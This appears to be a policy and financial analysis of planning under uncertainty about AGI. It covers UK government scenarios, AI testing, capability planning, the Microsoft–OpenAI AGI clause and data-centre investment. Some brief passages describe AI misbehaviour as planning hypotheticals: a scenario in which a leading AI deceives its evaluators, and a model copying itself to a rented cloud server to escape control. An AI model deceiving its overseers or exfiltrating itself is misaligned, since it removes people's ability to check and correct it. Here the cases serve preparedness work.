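The office made its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five questions that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Two extreme answers to each question gave 32 possible combinations. The office removed those that didn't make sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

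For the 2026 edition, the office worked with the AI Security Institute and the science and technology ministry. It separated job losses from the wider question of adoption, which brought the number of questions to six, and rewrote every scenario. It also replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. Even in "Slow Burn", AI becomes substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026, so none of the five scenarios covers what would happen if progress stopped.

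The middle worlds may also assume AI progress that is too slow. The office describes them as a continuation of current trends, with AI completing tasks by 2030 that take an experienced person a month or longer. Extending METR's trend, as earlier in this report, suggests that AI will complete tasks that take a working month between January 2027 and January 2028. The limits of METR's measure give the office some reason to be more cautious, but its evidence section still uses the outdated doubling time of about seven months. A department that plans to be ready by 2030 could therefore be late even if AI progress merely continues on its current trend.

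None of the scenarios includes action by the British government, so officials can test a policy by adding it to each one and seeing where it fails. They can also choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, or introduce a shock, such as the failure of agreed safety checks.

The office says departments have used the scenarios widely, but its only detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials assumed that AI would become highly capable and asked how the health system should use and govern it. They developed three scenarios further (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off), then interviewed clinicians, regulators and other specialists about the results. Leaving out the two scenarios in which AI advances slowly makes it harder to spot spending that pays off only if AI advances quickly. The office doesn't name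 any policy that the department changed as a result, so the scenarios' effect on decisions is hard to judge.

### Testing today's models

The AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, tests existing advanced models, some before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its tests give ministers evidence besides the companies' own claims, although it depends largely on developers to give it access voluntarily.

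A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability today, regardless of earlier forecasts. Failing to find a dangerous ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. The institute also cannot test a model that nobody has built yet, though it can forecast by extending the trend in past results, as it did with METR's time horizons.

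The Government Office for Science expects testing to become harder as AI improves. In its Take-Off scenario, the leading AI deceives the people checking it, so fixes seem to work and officials dismiss the warnings.

Mengesha and colleagues compare testing to a tripwire, which gives a warning only when the danger has arrived. If the government needs two years to pass a law and train a response team, a test a month before release comes far too late to start that work.

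### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning starts with what a government must be able to do. American planners have long used it in defence and homeland security. They imagine many different crises and look for abilities that would help in a large share of them, rather than asking which crisis is most likely.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to a rented cloud server. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order the server's owner to shut it down, without knowing whether this will happen in 2027 or 2035. Any question that nobody can answer reveals a gap in their preparations.

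Britain already does something similar for other emergencies. In 2026, the Cabinet Office led an assessment of all 23 of the country's response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team challenge the findings, Mengesha and colleagues report. They think this National Capabilities Assessment could cover AI if it had suitable scenarios, though no department is yet responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

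The choice of scenarios can distort planning. American homeland security planners based a national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list favoured responses to terrorism. They also kept using the same scenarios long after the threats had changed.

To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues chose their scenarios systematically. Their August 2026 pilot covered four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each threat, they picked three features, each with two possible values. For cyberattacks, the features were whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether it acted alone or needed human approval.

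Three such features give eight combinations for each threat, or 32 in all. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe when several fit. Some combinations apparently had no scenario, since the paper gives the total number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

They then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. For each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about a capability:

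- Does the crisis create a need for it?
- Could a competent government put it in place in time without preparing?
- Would the response fail without it?

If the crisis creates a need for the capability, the raters also score it from 1 to 3 on how much it would help and from 1 to 3 on how much using it would harm others. The two scores are separate because a drastic measure, such as shutting down a large cloud provider, could help a great deal and also cause great harm.

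A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it wants.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly and the response would fail without it |
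| Worst case | It passes the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

Coordinating government bodies and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was "decisive only", under which coordinating government bodies counted in 4% of scenarios and cutting off a model in use ranked first, with 32%. Coordination seems to help in almost any crisis but rarely ends one by itself. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute, so a government with most of them might still fail.

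These results are too weak to base a budget on. The team's own members assigned the ratings, and they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Rating the other 52 could change the ranking completely.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the ranking stays much the same under different rules, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules use the same test of effectiveness, and the only one with a stricter test gave a different order, so some of the agreement comes from the shared test.

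"No regret" is also a weaker claim here than usual. Every scenario in the pilot is a crisis, so the rule leaves out the resources wasted on preparing for a crisis that doesn't come. By the team's own rough comparison, only about 14% of its scenarios fit the government's Slow Burn world.

Two of the team's recommendations are inexpensive and make sense even if the ratings are wrong. The team wants the government to name a lead body for each type of AI crisis and to check its contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators in advance.

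### Choosing without probabilities

A government considering more expensive measures needs to account for futures in which they turn out to be unnecessary. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out in 2003, lets analysts do this without first agreeing on probabilities. They test a plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, change it and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

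Planners can compare policies by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. The table below uses invented numbers for three policies. Each cell gives the total loss in billions of pounds, including the cost of preparing and the damage done, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late | AGI never arrives | Largest regret |
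|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | 50 (0) | 45 (5) | 30 (30) | 30 |
| Core now, the rest after a warning | 70 (20) | 40 (0) | 10 (10) | 20 |
| Wait | 120 (70) | 45 (5) | 0 (0) | 70 |

If AGI arrives early, the full programme has the smallest loss, £50 billion. Waiting would lose £120 billion, and the £70 billion difference is its regret. Under a common rule called minimax regret, a government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the staged policy, at £20 billion. A government that cared only about its largest possible loss would choose the full programme, which never loses more than £50 billion.

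Minimax regret ignores how likely each future is. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving early, a 15% chance of arriving late and an 80% chance of never arriving, waiting would have the lowest average loss, about £13 billion against £17.5 billion for the staged policy. If the chances were 60%, 30% and 10%, the full programme would be best on average. Minimax regret selects the staged policy in both cases, so it can ignore useful evidence when forecasters have it.

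Adding an option nobody wants can also change which policy wins. Suppose someone proposes halting AI development, with losses of £35 billion if AGI would otherwise have come early, £80 billion if late and £100 billion if never. The halt has by far the largest regret of any policy. But it lowers the best possible loss in the early case to £35 billion, which raises the staged policy's largest regret to £35 billion. The full programme's largest regret stays at £30 billion, so that programme now wins even though neither policy has changed.

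The rule also doesn't remove the need to estimate damage, which may be as uncertain as the date. Without the halt, the staged policy is preferable only if its loss from early arrival stays below £80 billion. An analyst using robust decision making would vary the loss estimate and look for ways to reduce the loss, such as building the rest of the programme faster.

The staged policy also needs a warning that comes early enough to act on. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave open when a government should invest in capabilities it doesn't need yet. The Government Office for Science tells departments to ask what they could measure to know which of its scenarios is approaching, but leaves them to find the answer.

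## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract and its AGI clause

Companies signing a contract have to agree on when their rights and payments end, even if they can't predict when AGI will arrive. In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft's access to new technology would end when OpenAI reached AGI, but they had no date for AGI and no agreed test for it. In October 2025 they brought in outside judges to decide whether it had been reached, and in April 2026 they switched to calendar dates.

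### What Microsoft stood to lose

In 2019, OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but didn't want to become an ordinary product company. It announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the announcement and describes Microsoft's commercial rights as void once OpenAI achieved AGI. GeekWire, drawing on court documents, describes a narrower loss. By its account, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models, but Microsoft could have kept its existing products running for a while on increasingly outdated technology.

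The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter, and it doesn't specify whether physical work counts or whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI.

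OpenAI's stated mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and a non-profit board controlled the company. The clause let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without promising Microsoft the technology OpenAI considered most important. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying investors their capped return and then ending the relationship, as the investors had agreed it could.

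Microsoft probably thought it was giving up little, since most AI researchers still expected human-level machines to be decades away.

### The reported $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a different definition of AGI in 2023. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, the company would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which totaled about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, and it is unclear whether the profit test replaced the 2019 definition or was an additional condition.

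*Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (Maxwell, 2024) summarises the test as a system that "can generate" the profits. Under that wording, OpenAI might have argued that a forecast of a new model earning $100 billion met the test, while Microsoft could have insisted that the profits be earned first. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was just over $20 billion, before costs.

Microsoft's plans help to explain the figure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in early 2023, after investing about $13 billion, Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92 billion. According to California Insider, the target was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in less than four years. If the profit test rose with it, the threshold for AGI would have risen each year regardless of what the technology could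 do.

The reported definition depended on whether OpenAI could afford to pay its investors in full. That is easier to check than human-level ability, but it could give strange results. A model that did most jobs well might not count as AGI if it sold at a low price, while a set of narrow products might count if they were profitable enough.

### How the clause changed the bargaining

The clause became more important as forecasters expected AGI sooner and Microsoft invested more. OpenAI could use the possibility of declaring AGI to bargain for better terms without declaring it. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

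Such a clause is hard to plan around. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a company holds rights that last until AGI arrives or the end of 2032, whichever comes first. Under the illustrative probabilities used earlier, the rights would last about four and a half years on average, the same as a fixed term ending in mid-2031. But if the company's investment takes four years to pay off, the fixed term is long enough, while the AGI clause leaves a 35% chance of losing the rights before then.

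The average also doesn't reflect that Microsoft would have lost access to new models just as they became most valuable. Microsoft may have had few alternatives, since the companies announced in October 2025 that it could "now" pursue AGI independently, which implies that the earlier agreement had restricted this.

Microsoft also had bargaining power because it could veto major decisions at OpenAI. One of its executives testified that these included OpenAI's planned conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made a financing round conditional on completing the conversion by the end of 2025. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion by missing that date. OpenAI's threat to declare AGI put no similar deadline on Microsoft.

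OpenAI's board may also have been less free to use the clause than the contract implied, because a board that declared AGI against Microsoft's wishes might soon have been replaced. Microsoft had no board seat when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but text messages released in the lawsuit show its executives vetting candidates for the new board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered "No" to one candidate.

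### The October 2025 agreement

The companies signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025. It gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, according to Microsoft (2025). An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

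Several other terms still depended on AGI. The table compares them with the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced the following April.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive access to OpenAI's models for software developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Ended |
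| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

The rights to research methods may have been more important than they look, because AGI would probably exist first in OpenAI's internal research. These rights covered confidential techniques and models meant only for internal use. If the panel had confirmed that AGI had been reached, Microsoft would have lost them but kept its rights to the weights, or parameters, of finished models.

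The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but the companies didn't announce who would choose its members or what evidence the members would need. The Decoder objected that the companies with the most at stake were still deciding. Under the published terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and Microsoft had no way to start the process if OpenAI preferred to wait.

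OpenAI had a financial incentive to declare AGI early. Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC source, reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. At the 2025 level, that was about $4 billion a year. Verification of the declaration would have ended the revenue-share agreement and Microsoft's exclusivity, although OpenAI might still have owed some payments because the October terms spread them over a longer period. As a shareholder, Microsoft would have recovered only about a quarter of what OpenAI saved.

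### The 2026 amendment

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were "unchanged" (OpenAI (2026)), but they still didn't publish the definition. The same day, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. Directions on Microsoft (2026), from a firm that analyses the company, reports that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

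The clause was now a problem for OpenAI as well. The company wanted to sell more freely through other clouds, but some of Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI. OpenAI could either persuade a panel that it had built AGI or renegotiate, and it chose to renegotiate.

None of the terms announced on 27 April 2026 depends on AGI. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's non-exclusive licence lasts through 2032. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also reports that the expert panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI.

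Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the panel, the research rights or the compute thresholds, so some of those terms could still apply. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in September that they don't. He told reporters there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to TechTrenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026).

### What a panel would have faced

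At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, 129 days after the amendment, Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Days earlier, Altman had called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term," Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports. Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI's board could have adopted Brockman's view and declared AGI, ending Microsoft's access to future models. The October 2025 terms would have required outside experts to decide whether he was right.

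They would have had little evidence to use. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman named no definition or test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Neither score shows whether Astra can do most economically valuable work.

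OpenAI's GDPval test, which uses tasks from 44 occupations, is closer to that definition, but TechTrenches notes that the company left it out of Astra's launch materials. Even a high score would not have settled the matter, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs that last for months. A panel could reasonably have rejected the claim, though one using a looser standard could have accepted it.

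TechTrenches treats the timing as suspicious. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have gained billions from a successful AGI claim, but by September the claim had no known effect on its contract with Microsoft. That removes one reason to doubt Brockman, though he still had a new model to sell.

### An event, a verdict or a date

The three versions of the contract divided the risk differently.

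| Rights end when | Main risk | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI declares AGI | Sudden loss of access, or a lawsuit over what AGI means | Mostly Microsoft |
| Outsiders verify AGI | A mistaken verdict, and an end date nobody knows | Both companies |
| A fixed date arrives | AGI comes long before or after that date | OpenAI if it comes early, Microsoft if late |

Outside verification works well in some industries. Drug companies, for example, often agree to pay a partner when a regulator approves a medicine. The regulator exists independently of the contract and publishes its requirements, so neither company has to invent the test. No comparable authority certifies AGI. A panel could still work if the companies chose its members and agreed on tests in advance, but they would have to update those tests as AI changed.

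Because Microsoft's licence ends on a fixed date, nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived to know when it ends. On the illustrative probabilities, there is an even chance that AGI arrives before then. If it does, OpenAI has to share it with Microsoft for the rest of the term. If it doesn't, Microsoft has to negotiate again for the technology it had hoped to help create. Neither outcome is ideal, but each company can estimate the cost and knows when to start preparing.

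The fixed dates, however, don't serve the clause's original purpose. Microsoft can now use AGI commercially if OpenAI develops it before 2033, and the non-profit that once controlled OpenAI is a minority shareholder. The old clause was a weak safeguard because it kept AGI from Microsoft without requiring OpenAI to use it for everyone's benefit. Still, the companies removed it without announcing another way to serve that purpose.

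The cap on revenue payments deals with uncertain timing better than a date alone. If AI advances quickly and OpenAI's sales grow fast, OpenAI reaches the cap early and makes no further revenue payments. If progress is slow, the payments end after 2030. The companies didn't announce the size of the cap, but an accountant can tell when OpenAI has reached it.

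## Buying data centres before demand is known

Microsoft and OpenAI stopped using AGI as a deadline in their contract and set calendar dates instead. Contracts for computing power also have fixed dates, but the hard part is deciding how much to order. An AI developer has to reserve chips, buildings and electricity years before it knows what its models will be able to do or what customers will pay for them. If it reserves too little, it turns customers away and has less compute than its rivals for training. It usually has to pay for what it reserves, even if it doesn't use it all.

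The most detailed public evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before its initial public offering.

### How early companies have to order

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months. Anthropic has also ordered further ahead, reserving $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that should become available between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

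Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cloud agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for seven to ten years. Some of its power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A company that signs chip leases and 20-year power agreements is betting on demand for the chips it leases now and for three later generations of chips that will use the same power supply.

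Reuters saw an earlier, confidential prospectus and found that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending of at least $518 billion was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Some other payments depend on conditions, such as how much capacity the supplier delivers.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which owns large data centres and develops its own AI models, is more flexible. The investment firm inter.capital reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either company can leave with 90 days' notice. If demand disappeared, Anthropic could give notice and owe less than $4 billion instead of up to $45 billion. But SpaceX could also take its chips back when they were scarcest.

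### The size of the orders

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. After reporting first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

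Anthropic barely appears in totals like these because it rents almost everything. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing an amended prospectus, reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion by the end of September, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Some payments run to 2045.

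Estimates of the total in October ranged from $542 billion to $807 billion, largely because Anthropic had left it out of the first public version and analysts counted conditional agreements differently. Adding any of these estimates to the big four's spending would count some of the money twice, because Anthropic's payments to Amazon and Google will help pay for data centres that those companies have already counted.

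OpenAI has postponed its IPO until at least 2027 and hasn't published a prospectus. Sam Altman wrote on X in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. He expected its annualised revenue (its latest revenue scaled up to a full year) to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. The commitments are roughly 70 times that amount.

### Who pays

Alphabet and Meta make large profits from advertising, but by October 2026 even they were seeking new funding for data centres, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic depends much more on outside funding. On 18 November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), raising about $79 billion before fees. Eight days earlier, it had expected to sell about 800 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration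 Statement* (2026).

Anthropic also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. That and the IPO money would cover less than a quarter of its commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or more investors, and lenders see some risk. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

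Landlords and cloud companies borrow and build because Anthropic has promised to pay them. Some also invest in it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google has committed up to $40 billion and expects about $114.5 billion in return. Alphabet and Amazon each own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If Anthropic's customers stopped paying, both would lose a very large buyer of compute and much of the value of their shares in Anthropic at the same time.

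### How much to buy

The standard model for this decision is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to choose in the morning how many newspapers to buy. Let Cu be the cost of each missing unit of capacity, mainly lost profit, and Co the cost of each idle unit. Suppose a company is considering one more unit, and the chance that demand fits within the capacity it already has is p. The extra unit sits idle with probability p, which costs Co. With probability 1 − p a customer needs it, which saves Cu. The company should keep buying until the two balance:

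(1 − p) × Cu = p × Co, so p = Cu/(Cu + Co)

If each missing unit of capacity costs a company 70 and each idle one costs 30, the company should buy enough to meet demand in 70% of the futures it considers possible. If the costs are reversed, it should buy enough for only 30% of them.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 12 gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

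| Capacity bought | Chance that demand fits | Expected cost if missing = 70, idle = 30 | Expected cost if missing = 30, idle = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 30% | 185 | 105 |
| 7 GW | 50% | 125 | 125 |
| 9 GW | 70% | 105 | 185 |

Two companies with the same forecast can therefore sensibly buy very different amounts. The company in the first case buys more because it would lose more by running short, not because it is more optimistic about AI.

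Amodei gave Patel a simplified example that fits the formula. Half of a company's compute serves customers, and every $50 billion of that half supports $150 billion of revenue. The company loses two dollars of profit for each dollar of compute it lacks and wastes one dollar for each dollar of compute left idle, so it should buy enough to meet demand in two-thirds of possible futures. The same calculation using Anthropic's actual results for the first half of 2026 gives more than 80%, even after fees to the companies that resell its models, assuming it could sell the extra capacity at the same prices.

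### Adding the risk of bankruptcy

The formula assumes the tenth idle gigawatt is no worse than the first. This is wrong for a company with limited cash, because with enough idle capacity it can't pay its bills.

Suppose the company in the first case can afford 3 idle gigawatts but fails if it has more, which costs its owners another 200. At 9 gigawatts, it fails if demand is below 6, a 40% chance. This adds 80 to the expected cost, bringing it to 185. At 7 gigawatts, it fails only if demand is below 4, and the expected cost is 165, the lowest possible. A richer company with the same forecast and the same costs per unit would still buy 9.

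If failure costs 400 or more, the best choice is 5 gigawatts. At that size, demand can't fall low enough to ruin the company, but 70% of the time it will have to turn customers away.

All these numbers are invented, and a real company doesn't know the range of possible demand or how likely each level is. Demand also depends partly on capacity, since a developer with more compute can train a better AI system and attract more customers. The model is more useful for explaining why companies with similar views of AI behave differently than for deciding what any of them should buy.

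### Companies that can afford a mistake

In July 2024 a bank analyst asked Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, whether the industry might have built too much by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us" (Alphabet, 2024). He argued that surplus infrastructure lasts a long time and that Google could use it elsewhere in its business.

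In the model's terms, he was claiming that Co is low, which is plausible for Google because it can use spare computers for search, video or cloud customers. But the argument is stronger for buildings and power connections than for AI chips, which lose value as faster ones appear. Alphabet's spending has also grown since then, from $13 billion in that quarter to an average of about $50 billion a quarter under its 2026 plan. A surplus that Google could have absorbed in 2024 might be much harder to absorb now.

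So far, demand has supported Pichai. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), he reported that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year, driven by demand for AI. But Anthropic is one of Google's cloud customers, so this growth isn't fully independent of the investment boom.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought the risk of building too slowly was higher. A company that built for superintelligence in five years would be "just out of position" if it was possible in three, he warned (Fortune, 2025). Sherwood News journalist Rani Molla reports in *Zuckerberg* that he also called an AI bubble "quite possible". Meta planned to spend $600 billion in the United States through 2028 on data centres, hiring and other business costs.

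Zuckerberg considered only the possibility that superintelligence arrives later than planned. If Meta builds for superintelligence in three years and it takes five, the company will have two years of bills for capacity that it may not need, and many of its chips will be outdated when the demand comes. He can accept this risk because Meta can survive the loss. According to the news aggregator Particle News, he contrasted Meta with privately funded laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and said Meta was not at risk of going out of business.

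### A company that might not survive one

Amodei expects powerful AI at least as soon as Zuckerberg does. He told Patel he saw roughly an even chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and at least a 95% chance within ten. He was less sure how quickly such systems would earn money. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or possibly five, because even a cure for a disease has to be tested in trials and manufactured.

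At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, so Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion a year of compute for delivery then. But if revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion, and if the tenfold growth came a year late, only $100 billion. Amodei said that after such an order, the company would go bankrupt even with $800 billion in revenue, and that no hedge could prevent it. Anthropic therefore bought an amount of compute that could support hundreds of billions in revenue, and accepted that it might have to turn some customers away.

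Patel thought this was inconsistent. He argued that someone who really expected a country of geniuses within three years should buy as much compute as possible. If other companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. He suggested that Anthropic seemed to be buying compute as if trillions in revenue were ten years away.

The bankruptcy model resolves much of this, because a company can be almost certain that demand will come and still be unable to pay for capacity that sits idle until it does. But Patel has found a weakness in Amodei's position. As Amodei himself pointed out, compute that no customer wants can still train better models, so it isn't wasted if AI research is about to become hugely productive. Amodei replied that returns diminish once a company spends tens of billions on research. The company would also need investors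 to cover this year's rent on compute used for research instead of sold to customers.

Amodei claimed to be more careful than some of his competitors, who he suspected had not "written down the spreadsheet". He had an interest in sounding prudent to investors. Still, Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments, spread over up to two decades, are far below the $5 trillion over five years that he said would be reckless.

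### Planning for ten and meeting eighty

Anthropic soon found that it had bought too little. Amodei said in May, according to the French site Clubic, that the company had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eighty times in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue roughly tripled in those three months, a pace that would multiply it by 81 over a full year.

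Later quarters looked very different. Tenfold annual growth requires about 78% each quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth in the quarter | If it continued for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About 200%, by Amodei's account | About 80-fold |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 145% | 36-fold |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6-fold |

By the third quarter, growth had fallen below the planned rate. Another quarter of 47% growth would still bring quarterly revenue to about $25 billion, or $100 billion annualised, almost exactly where tenfold growth would have put it at the end of the year. The yearly forecast may turn out to be very accurate, even though the growth rate it assumed was far too low for the first quarter and too high by the third.

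A company can't easily make up for a bad quarter, because new data centres take more than a year to build. Anthropic turned to existing capacity, signing a contract with SpaceX in May. By October, the two companies had signed agreements worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

It's unclear why growth slowed. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, which would mean it could have sold more. Mowshowitz puts more weight on disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI. If he is right, some of any extra capacity for serving customers would have sat idle that summer. A planner looking only at the revenue figures could conclude that the company should order either more or less compute next.

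### Is it a bubble?

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it, which gives people who call the spending a bubble a good argument. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing, while many customers could cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Customers' outstanding commitments to Anthropic were only about $10.8 billion at the end of June. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

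The price of processing text with AI has also fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. Customers can switch to freely downloadable models, which trail the best ones by only about four months. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a single disappointing generation could sharply reduce its revenue while its rent stayed the same.

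The losses could spread because the same companies are investors, suppliers and customers. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: share prices fall, borrowers struggle to repay their debts, and suppliers don't get the revenue they were counting on.

The reply is that customers are paying much more each year. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and it passed $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was up 1,368% on a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure costs rose 300%. Each dollar spent on compute brought in $2.08, up from 40 cents at the start of 2025. Nearly 12,000 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO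 filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

A Morningstar analyst calculated that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace.

Anthropic's reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is weak evidence for a bubble. About $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's own value. Its operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $693 million. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and then lost $567 million in the third.

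These figures make it hard to deny that there is real demand for AI, but they are less useful for judging whether Anthropic can afford what it has ordered, because most of those bills haven't arrived. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by half to cover those deals alone. That could take a few months at recent growth rates, but the company would be in serious trouble if growth stopped.

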